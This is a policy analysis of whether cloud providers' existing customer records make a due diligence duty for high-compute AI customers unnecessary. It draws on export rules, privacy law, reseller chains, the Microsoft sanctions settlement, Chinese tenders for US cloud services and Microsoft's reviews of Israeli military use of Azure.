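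An agency can also use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name and address, session times, network addresses, and "means and source of payment", a phrase that later appeared in both the 2024 proposal and SB 1047. That list does not include the text of a ticket, for which prosecutors would normally need a court order. To get one, they must show reasonable grounds to believe that the ticket is relevant and material to a criminal investigation. If Velden's protein research is lawful, there may be no such investigation. Export rules separately require companies to keep records of controlled transactions and produce them for BIS, but it is unclear how far that duty covers a cloud customer's tickets.

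EU law also limits the sharing of tickets that contain personal data. The GDPR's introductory text accepts that a company may have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime or security threat in an individual case. But in a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle rely on that interest to share data with police for the general purpose of preventing and detecting crime. A provider would therefore be in a stronger legal position if it sent an authority one suspicious ticket than if it sent a monthly file on every large customer.

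This complicates Egan and Heim's plan for providers to report high-risk customers to the US government. A regulation cannot ordinarily override a statute, so a reporting duty might need new legislation or the customer's consent, which providers could include in their contracts. AWS's privacy notice already mentions releasing account information to protect the security of AWS, its customers "or others". That is broader than the Act's exceptions, but a court might not accept a general notice as consent.

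## Resellers and the customer's own customers

Velden plans to sell manufacturers access to its models, and the manufacturers will not need accounts with Velden's cloud provider. Item 11 covers them and any other end users, meaning those who actually use the compute, regardless of who signed the contract. How likely the provider is to know their names depends on who passes the compute on to them and how.

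### Four ways to pass on computing

A *reseller* buys cloud services from a hyperscaler and sells them to its own customers. A hospital in Lyon might use one to get support in French and a single bill for all its software. The hospital's staff log in to the machines, but the reseller pays the hyperscaler.

A *managed service provider* also runs the machines. Its engineers log in for the client, who may never see the controls. They can work in an account the client opened or put several clients' systems in their own account.

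A *sublessee* rents capacity from a customer that has more than it needs. If Brannock Freight finished its AI project after eight months and its contract allowed subleasing, it might rent its 1,000 chips to another company for the remaining four months. The hyperscaler would still bill Brannock the same amount.

Velden belongs to a fourth group, customers that sell a service built on rented compute. So many websites and apps work this way that a complete list of a hyperscaler's indirect users, which nobody has proposed collecting, would include much of the world's population.

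| Arrangement | Who signs with the hyperscaler | Who pays it | Who logs in to the machines | Whom it can name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The reseller; often the end customer also accepts standard terms | The reseller | The end customer | The reseller, and any end customer the reseller registers |
| Managed service provider | The client or the service provider | Either | Mostly the service provider's engineers | The client, if it owns the account; otherwise the service provider |
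| Sublessee | The original customer | The original customer | The sublessee, using access the customer gives it | The original customer |
| Service built on rented compute | The company selling the service | The same company | Its own engineers | The same company |

### What providers require of resellers

A reseller signs a partner agreement, which sets its discount and normally requires it to obey sanctions and export law. The hyperscaler has good reason to investigate the reseller, because the reseller will owe it money and use its name to win business. The agreement alone does not identify the reseller's customers.

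A cloud provider can learn who a reseller's customers are when the reseller has to register them. In Microsoft's Cloud Solution Provider programme, the reseller creates a separate "tenant" for each customer, an area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. The reseller enters the customer's name, address and a contact person, and the customer has to accept an agreement with Microsoft. Even if the reseller buys through a distributor, Microsoft still has the end customer's name.

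Registration gives the hyperscaler a version of items 1, 2 and 3, and the tenant's usage record covers much of item 10. But the reseller enters the registration details, so they may be no more accurate than the reseller's checks. The reseller also keeps the credit file and most of the sales correspondence, which would contain any evidence on items 8 and 9. Resellers can be reluctant to share more than they must, because the hyperscaler's sales staff could approach the customer directly.

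For ordinary customers, providers rely on resale bans. Standard cloud contracts generally forbid customers to resell cloud services alone but let them sell applications that run on those services. The two can be hard to distinguish. A company might rent 1,000 chips, install software for managing training runs, and let its clients train their own models. It could call this an application, though its clients are mostly paying for the chips.

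AWS's standard agreement also makes customers responsible for what their end users do. Terms like these give a provider grounds to close an account, but the provider cannot learn from them that a sublessee exists. An audit clause like the one Katten recommends would let the provider demand the customer's client list, but someone at the provider would have to think to ask for it.

### The Microsoft settlement of 2023

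Microsoft lost track of some end customers when it sold software through resellers in Russia. OFAC (2023) describes one sales model in which Microsoft's Russian subsidiary worked with local companies called Licensing Solution Partners to find customers and negotiate bulk agreements. The partner then settled the final price with the customer and signed the supply contract. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the partner once a year, and the partner collected payment from the customer. Microsoft's invoices therefore named the partner, even when Microsoft's own staff had negotiated with the customer.

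In some of these programmes, resellers and distributors did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about the end customers, and Microsoft did not get it any other way. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between July 2012 and April 2019, involving sales and services worth about $12.1 million that benefited more than 100 sanctioned parties. Of these violations, 1,252 came under the Ukraine and Russia sanctions, and the rest concerned Cuba, Iran and Syria.

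Missing information was only part of the problem. After OFAC sanctioned the Russian company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft screened and rejected one of its subsidiaries. Some Microsoft Russia employees then arranged the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. In other cases, a reseller passed on the end customer's name, but Microsoft's screening system failed to combine it with addresses and tax numbers in Microsoft's other databases.

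The U.S. Treasury's *Microsoft to Pay Over $3.3M in Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023), a joint release with the Commerce Department, covers BIS's side of the case. On seven occasions in 2016 and 2017, employees of Microsoft Russia caused another Microsoft subsidiary to sell licences that would give two organisations on the Entity List access to software. One was a federal institution involved in building the bridge from Russia to Crimea, and the other was United Shipbuilding Corporation, which develops and builds Russian warships.

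The employees ordered licences for the first organisation in the names of parties that were not on the list. Extra licences for the shipbuilder were added to agreements held by its unlisted affiliates. Registering end customers would not have prevented this, since each order already named a customer.

Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC $2,980,265.86 and BIS $624,013. BIS credited it $276,382 for the OFAC settlement, so Microsoft owed $3,327,896.86 in total. OFAC could have fined it up to $404.6 million, but OFAC judged the case non-egregious, and Microsoft had reported the violations itself.

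Microsoft closed the sanctioned parties' accounts, deactivated their licence keys, and dismissed or disciplined the employees. It also cut the number of resellers it used in Russia and vetted the ones it kept. Until Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, a "High Risk Deal Desk" had to clear Russian service contracts. Its staff examined the end customer and the deal's structure to work out who would benefit from Microsoft's services. This closely matches item 11 and shows that a hyperscaler can do such checks before signing. OFAC describes the desk's review only for Russia, where Microsoft already knew it had a problem.

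To identify the end customers afterwards, Microsoft reviewed thousands of past transactions, researched ownership, and had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read the correspondence.

A cloud provider controls the machines it rents out and can switch them off, whereas these customers installed Microsoft's software on their own devices or networks. But the software relied on Microsoft's servers for activation and updates, so Microsoft was serving computers whose owners it could not always identify. A cloud provider could be in the same position with a sublessee.

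### Chinese tenders for US cloud services

Public institutions in China often buy through published tenders, or invitations to suppliers. Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, an August 2024 investigation, draws on more than 50 tender documents from the previous year. At least 11 state-linked organisations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named AWS, which they accessed through Chinese intermediaries. US regulations did not then prohibit such access.

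Shenzhen University paid Yunda Technology 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that amount would rent one eight-chip machine for about seven weeks.

Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* includes a vocational college in Fujian that paid another intermediary 85,000 yuan for an AWS account. The tender mentions access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, but at the same $3 rate, the college could have rented 4,000 chips for only about an hour. AWS replied that most of the "small tender" was for skills training and that the cloud services used none of the restricted chips. To say that, AWS must have been able to trace the purchase once Reuters supplied the college's name, either in its own usage records or by asking the intermediary.

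A state-backed centre for chip-design software said it had spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3. Anthropic told Reuters it did not allow customers or end users in China to use Claude, though foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could if they were in a supported region. Anthropic has since barred subsidiaries with majority Chinese ownership. A fourth organisation, Zhejiang Lab, said it had not made its planned purchase from AWS.

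Other tenders concerned Microsoft. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI's models on Azure from a local technology company. Microsoft did not respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI said that Microsoft's policies governed the Azure service. AWS said that it complied with all applicable US laws. After Reuters contacted Amazon, it added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts to say that some services were unavailable in its China regions, and deleted several promotional posts.

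The largest request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the 4,000 chips would have had a total TPP of about 20 million, well above the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A company in Hefei won the contract in April 2024, but Reuters could not determine whose cloud it used. The United States put the university on the Entity List the next month.

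Tenders are good evidence of what a buyer wanted and often of which intermediary it paid, but much weaker evidence of which chips the buyer used or what the hyperscaler knew. Private Chinese companies seldom have to publish tenders, so a review of tenders would miss most of these companies, including any that rented far more computing than a university.

### Intermediary cases in 2025 and 2026

The large cases journalists have documented since then mostly concern smaller operators. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was getting access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Aivres, a US server maker, had sold 32 racks containing the chips to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company that had INF Tech as a customer. By the per-rack estimate in National Law Review (2026), 32 racks have about 83 million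 TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold.

Indosat knew whom it was serving, but how much the companies above it in the supply chain knew is an open question. The November 2026 rule now requires a server supplier to ask that question.

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, was using Nvidia chips in Osaka through Datasection, a small Japanese data centre company. No hyperscaler sold the computing in this case.

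In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Some of the access came through proxy services, which hold many accounts and resell their use. According to Anthropic, these services spread requests across its own system and larger cloud platforms run by other companies. Because the services sold a model's answers, the case provides little evidence about who rents whole clusters.

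These reports do not show that hyperscalers have fewer hidden end users than small operators. When a small company imports servers for one large tenant, a journalist can trace the servers, but a restricted company using the same number of chips at AWS would be one of a great many users on machines that AWS had bought for general use.

### A chain of three companies

Suppose the hyperscaler cannot supply Velden's next 1,000 H100s until autumn. Velden gets them sooner from Kestrel Cloud, an invented Dutch reseller that has already reserved capacity in the hyperscaler's Irish data centre. Kestrel registers Velden as its end customer. Velden uses the chips to train a version of its model for the battery maker in Shenzhen, and then sends the company the finished model.

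| | Kestrel Cloud | Velden | The battery maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a contract with | The hyperscaler | Kestrel, plus the hyperscaler's standard terms | Velden |
| Pays | The hyperscaler | Kestrel | Velden |
| Uses | Partner and billing tools | 1,000 chips | The finished model |
| What the hyperscaler has on file | Contract, credit file, payments | Name, address, contact, access logs, usage | Nothing |

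The hyperscaler's records identify no one beyond Velden. If Kestrel ran the training job in its own account as a managed service provider, the records would identify no one beyond Kestrel, and the access logs would contain only the usernames of Kestrel's engineers.

The hyperscaler is unlikely to detect the battery maker from technical records. A model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up about 200 gigabytes. Sending it out of the cloud at a typical price of 9 cents per gigabyte would add $18 to a monthly bill of about $2.2 million. The receiving address might be in Shenzhen, but Velden could just as easily download the model to its Dublin office and send it on from there.

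If the battery maker's engineers logged in to watch the training, the access log might contain a Chinese IP address. They do not need to log in, because Velden can email them the results.

Velden itself has the battery maker's name, a signed contract and a record of payment. If the hyperscaler asked which companies Velden trained models for, Velden might be able to answer in one line. The question would be less useful to ask a developer whose model serves millions of people, and Velden's answer would not reveal whether the battery maker was passing the model to someone else.

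### Computing "to or for" a restricted company

The company that matters most under the November 2026 rule does not appear in the hyperscaler's file. National Law Review explains that the rule covers access through an intermediary as well as models trained for such a company. The hyperscaler may therefore need a licence for the Irish chips because of a company two contracts away.

If neither Velden nor Kestrel has mentioned the battery maker, the hyperscaler may lack the knowledge that triggers the rule. But WilmerHale concludes that companies need to look harder at "more attenuated customers". Earlier BIS guidance refers exporters to warning signs that a customer may be training models for companies headquartered in China.

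Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* notes that BIS had already told chip exporters to treat it as a warning sign when a customer that rents out computing "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. Kestrel could truthfully affirm this about Velden, its only user in the chain. Katten says "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the licence requirement in an allied country, but Kestrel is quite open about its customer.

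The rule's ownership checks could miss the battery maker too, because it owns no part of Kestrel or Velden. The hyperscaler could answer its server supplier's questions about both companies accurately without learning why it needs a licence. The rule's note on due diligence also calls for enough information to verify compliance with the whole rule, which arguably includes asking customers whom they train models for. The quoted wording does not specify how far down the chain the questions must go.

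BIS asks for names more directly in its January 2026 licensing policy in the Federal Register (2026). An applicant to export certain advanced chips must list remote end users that are located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A hyperscaler could not complete such a list for the Irish chips from its own records. It would also have to decide whether a company that only receives a finished model counts as a remote end user.

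It is also unclear whether the computing "for" the battery maker includes all the capacity Velden used to train its existing model, or only the part it used to adapt that model. Velden trained the model on 4,000 chips, with more than 63 million TPP, and sells access to it to many manufacturers. If Velden used only 100 H100s to adapt it for the battery maker, those chips would have about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold. The hyperscaler could calculate the larger figure from its usage records, but it would need Velden's help to calculate the smaller one.

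## Whether existing records make a due diligence duty unnecessary

A hyperscaler may have no record of a battery maker two contracts away, but it has a lot on file about Velden itself. If those files are good enough, a law requiring due diligence on high-compute customers would mostly make providers repeat work they have already done. For that to be true, five premises have to hold:

1. The provider already has the facts that a duty would ask for.
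2. Those facts are accurate.
3. The provider can bring them together from its different departments.
4. The law and the provider's contracts allow it to use them for this purpose.
5. Someone looks at the result and acts on it.

All five have to hold for the same customer. If each held for 80 percent of large customers and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold for about 33 percent (0.8⁵). In practice the failures probably cluster, since a customer that hides its owner is also more likely to misdescribe its plans. That would raise the share, though never above 80 percent. But the remaining customers would probably include many of the ones a government worries about.

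### What the industry told BIS

In comments on BIS's 2024 proposal, cloud providers' trade associations came close to denying this argument's first premise, at least for AI, even though providers might seem the likeliest to make the argument. The Software & Information Industry Association, whose nearly 400 members include cloud providers, told BIS that all a provider can normally see that bears on a customer's model is how much computing the customer uses and on what type of infrastructure (SIIA, 2024). It said providers do not have information about their customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices.

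In a joint letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and ten other groups, including SIIA and the US Chamber of Commerce, made the slightly more careful claim that providers do not "readily" have access to such information (CCIA, 2024).

SIIA's statement is too sweeping for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission found that both gave their cloud partners far more information than SIIA described. But both developers are American, and the 2024 proposal covered foreign customers, so SIIA may have been right about most of the companies it had in mind. The statement is roughly right about Velden, whose provider learns about its training methods only when Velden volunteers them.

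SIIA also said it knew of no major provider anywhere that used identity procedures like the ones BIS proposed. The associations' main objection was that collecting the information would do little to stop hackers and that providers had better methods, not that providers had already collected it.

The joint letter lists some of these methods: requirements for opening an account, risk analysis based on how an account is used, processes to detect and stop suspicious activity, and quick responses to incidents. It says members use them "in many instances". NSTAC likewise found that some providers follow the best practices for detecting fraud and abuse. It recommended that a task force from government and industry agree on those practices before the Commerce Department required anyone to collect identity data.

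The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department exempt a provider that had a good enough programme for deterring abuse. The joint letter called for BIS to strengthen this exemption and put more weight on it than on identity checks. SIIA went further and asked BIS to require providers to adopt the best practices. So one of the proposal's main opponents accepted that voluntary practice was not enough, at least against hacking.

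Checks on behaviour work well for detecting hacking because attacks tend to produce unusual traffic, such as an account suddenly probing thousands of other computers. They would not catch Velden's switch to proteins or a change in who controls its Singapore parent.

### If providers already have the facts, a duty would be cheap

The first premise also supports the opposite conclusion. If a provider already has the facts, copying them into one file and having someone read it should not cost much. A critic who expects the duty to be expensive is conceding that providers would have to find out something new, and so will find it hard to call the duty redundant as well.

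SIIA estimated that the proposed identity programme would cost $2.5 billion a year. It started from an estimate that US banks spent $25 billion on know-your-customer compliance in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue, and applied the same percentage to the US cloud infrastructure industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. SIIA noted that this was far above BIS's estimate.

The method is sound only if the cost of checking a customer rises with its spending, but the work is roughly the same whether the customer rents 1,000 chips or 10,000. Velden spends about $105 million a year, and 5.2 percent of that is $5.5 million, enough to pay a sizeable law firm to work only on investigating Velden. If a provider had 500 high-compute customers and spent $20,000 a year on each, the total would be $10 million. SIIA was pricing a rule with no minimum size, so its figure is of little use for estimating the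 cost of a duty that covered only the largest customers.

Some of its other objections apply at least as strongly to large customers. Providers would have to renegotiate existing contracts, and foreign customers might refuse to disclose how they train their models. One company told NSTAC that another government's identity rules had significantly hurt its business in that country because customers did not want to provide the extra information.

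A provider can produce Velden's name, address and chip count in minutes, so a duty to record them would take little effort and add almost nothing. A duty would make the most difference in finding out who stands behind Velden's investors or what its model can do, though this would take more effort and might annoy the customer.

### Small accounts and large customers

Much of the 2024 debate was about foreign hackers who rent a few servers, not companies like Velden. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes how hackers open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. They can also buy stolen logins, often for accounts their owners no longer use.

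NSTAC concluded that verifying foreign customers' identities would be unlikely to reduce this abuse. People who briefed the committee said that hackers working for governments, who are the most dangerous, are also the best at passing for Americans. Demand for stolen identities might grow, and some hackers would move to foreign providers that do not cooperate with US investigators.

Each of these objections has to be weighed again for a customer that wants thousands of AI chips.

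| Objection | Small account | High-compute customer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals will use false identities | Strong; the account may last only a day | Weaker; staff have met the customer, but a real company can still hide its owner |
| Cloud accounts open too quickly for checks | Strong; signing up takes minutes | Weak; the contract takes weeks |
| Criminals will hijack existing accounts | Strong; nobody may notice for months | Weak; 4,000 stolen chips would add $288,000 a day to the victim's bill |
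| Customers will move abroad | Strong; one server is easy to replace | Mixed; fewer providers have clusters that size |
| Checks intrude on privacy | Strong; they affect millions of people | Weaker; they affect some directors, managers and owners |
| The real user is behind a reseller | Applies | Applies |

The November 2026 rule also weakens the point about moving abroad, because it covers foreign companies' data centres too. But a customer could still move to avoid questions about biology, for example, because the rule doesn't include any.

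NSTAC's conclusions are not about large customers, and the limits of its study further weaken them as evidence against a duty. The White House had asked the committee to keep to a "voluntary, private sector-driven" model. The committee saw no rigorous studies of the possible policies and could not get data to compare cloud providers with banks, so its view of identity checks rests mainly on its briefers' opinions. Some government briefers expected the checks to make threats easier to monitor, but another admitted having no data to show that they would be useful.

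Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported the identity requirement in their comment to BIS. They called it an important step despite its limitations, and thought it would help US providers identify potentially malicious customers. But they wanted BIS to postpone the reporting of AI training until allied countries adopted similar rules, because a rule that applied only to US providers could push AI developers, good and bad, towards foreign ones. They also asked BIS to explain more clearly what risk the reporting was meant to address.

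Neither NSTAC nor the associations tested whether a provider's existing files on a large customer would be good enough. A 2025 case at Microsoft comes closer to such a test.

### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft sold software, storage and ready-made AI services to the Israeli Ministry of Defense. Early in 2025, news reports described the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology during the war in Gaza. After employees and members of the public raised concerns, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to find out more.

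Microsoft (2025) published the result on 15 May. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

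On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the customer was Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, and the system had reportedly been storing calls since 2022. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly showed that the company's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit.

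Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the Guardian's report, the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees about the first findings on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the reviewers had concentrated on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of the ministry's content. They had still found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

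Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, reports that Covington later finished its work without changing these findings. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services in line with the terms.

The case shows how much more a reviewer can get from an ordinary bill when there is a specific allegation to test. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* repeats insiders' description of the system's scale as "a million calls an hour". Suppose the average call lasts three minutes and each second of audio takes up 8,000 bytes, a standard rate for telephone calls. A million calls then take up 1.44 terabytes, and at that pace the unit would store about 34.6 terabytes a day:

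11,500 ÷ 34.6 ≈ 332 days.

With compressed audio or fewer calls, this would take several years. Either way, someone who had read the allegation could check whether the storage bill had grown at a plausible speed, but without the allegation they might assume the 11,500 terabytes were video, satellite images or backups. Microsoft's public statements contain no storage figures, so outsiders cannot make this check properly.

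### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft has offered only a partial explanation. It said in August that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". These allowed Covington to look for one unit, one kind of data and one group of data centres, while the May reviewers had looked broadly for evidence of harm. But the narrower search doesn't fully explain why the May review had also concluded that the ministry was following the terms of service.

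The first reviewers may also have trusted unreliable staff. Arab News' *Unit 8200 uses Azure cloud service to store millions of phone calls* relays the Guardian's account that the May conclusion relied on assurances from Microsoft staff in Israel, and senior executives in the United States had come to doubt them. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* cites a report in Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, that headquarters had limited trust in the local managers' dealings with the defence establishment. Microsoft declined to comment on that report. Both accounts are second-hand and depend on unnamed sources.

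Providers' usage records may be much more accurate than their account managers' descriptions of what customers are doing. Microsoft, for example, bills from its usage records, so a large error in them would cost it money or start a dispute with the customer. Nobody loses money when an account manager gives headquarters a wrong or incomplete description.

The New Arab reports, based on leaked documents and interviews, that Microsoft engineers worked closely with Israeli intelligence on the system. Microsoft says it had "no information" about the surveillance of civilians. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer can help a customer build secure storage without learning what will go into it, much as Velden's architect could design a cluster without knowing the subject of the model.

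Microsoft's follow-up steps suggest another obstacle to bringing records together. One step concerns its oversight of employees who hold security clearances outside the United States. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes these as clearances issued by foreign governments. Even if the company connected its databases, an employee with such a clearance might know a customer's purpose and be legally unable to tell headquarters.

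The second review was also limited. According to The Decoder, the Guardian's intelligence sources said the military had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft could establish from its own records where the ministry stored data and which services it bought, but not what officers did with a particular call.

The ministry's bills were also more informative than Velden's would be, because they included ready-made AI services such as translation.

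### Permission to use the records

Microsoft had reason to search its records because it suspected that a customer had broken its terms of service. Velden's provider would have no such reason to look into the switch to proteins.

SIIA argued that parts of the 2024 proposal were illegal. It cited the Stored Communications Act, which complicates any plan to report customers to the US government. It also claimed that logging customers' IP addresses would amount to using a "pen register", a tool for recording whom someone communicates with, which US law forbids without a court order. This seems overstated for logs that providers already keep, because the same law has exceptions for operating and protecting a service and for users' consent. A log that a provider kept only because the government wanted it would be harder to justify.

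Legal uncertainty can discourage a company from sharing what it knows even when the law would support it. NSTAC found that companies often hesitate to share information about threats because the possible penalties are easier to imagine than the benefits. It also noted that some US cloud companies have formed partnerships with European providers that restrict the US companies' access to data, to meet demands for digital "sovereignty". A hyperscaler in such a partnership might lack some of the records.

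A legal duty could remove part of this problem. US law protects banks from being sued for reporting suspicious transactions, and Congress could give cloud providers similar protection under a new rule. A compliance team would then have clearer permission to report than an old contract gives it, at least under US law.

### Who would have asked

The unit's system had reportedly been running for about three years before the Guardian's article. During that time Microsoft billed for the storage, and its staff wrote the emails that Covington later read. Microsoft began both of its reviews after news reports. Smith thanked the Guardian and said the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

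Nothing in Microsoft's public account suggests that it was about to ask the same question in a routine check, though someone there might eventually have asked it without the Guardian. Journalists are also an unreliable substitute for routine checks. In this case they had leaked documents, intelligence officers who talked to them and a war followed around the world. A materials company in Dublin is unlikely to get that kind of attention.

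A provider can also have reasons not to look for abuse. NSTAC says that a company that finds abuse on its own network may face complaints or legal claims from customers and regulators if it acts, but may be liable to the victims if it does nothing. Not searching avoids the immediate problem, and some experts told the committee that smaller providers in particular respond this way. A provider also has little legal protection if it cuts off an innocent customer. If that customer were Velden, the provider would lose $8.6 million a month, and the account manager might lose a bonus.

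Microsoft has since begun strengthening its reviews before it signs national security contracts and reconsidering what should trigger extra due diligence. Employees can now report concerns about how the company develops or deploys its technology, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. The support engineer who reads that Velden has moved to proteins could report the remark there, but the channel is for suspected breaches of company policy, and she might not think this was one.

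These are voluntary changes at one company. Microsoft's summary mentions reports that the ministry planned to move its data to a competing cloud, which the Guardian's sources identified as AWS. A new provider has no records of its own on the customer, only the customer's description of its plans and any news coverage the provider has read. A due diligence duty that applied to every provider would at least require the new one to make inquiries.

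A due diligence duty might not lead providers to ask useful questions. SIIA warned that broad reporting would bury BIS in irrelevant data, and some of the financial-sector representatives who spoke to NSTAC thought their own know-your-customer rules were of limited use. A provider could comply with a badly written rule by having Velden fill in a form that nobody reads. To add much to the existing records, a duty would have to make a particular person responsible for reading them when a customer crosses the compute threshold and asking the customer about anything missing. That person would also need to review the records again when the customer changed hands or ordered far more chips than its project required.
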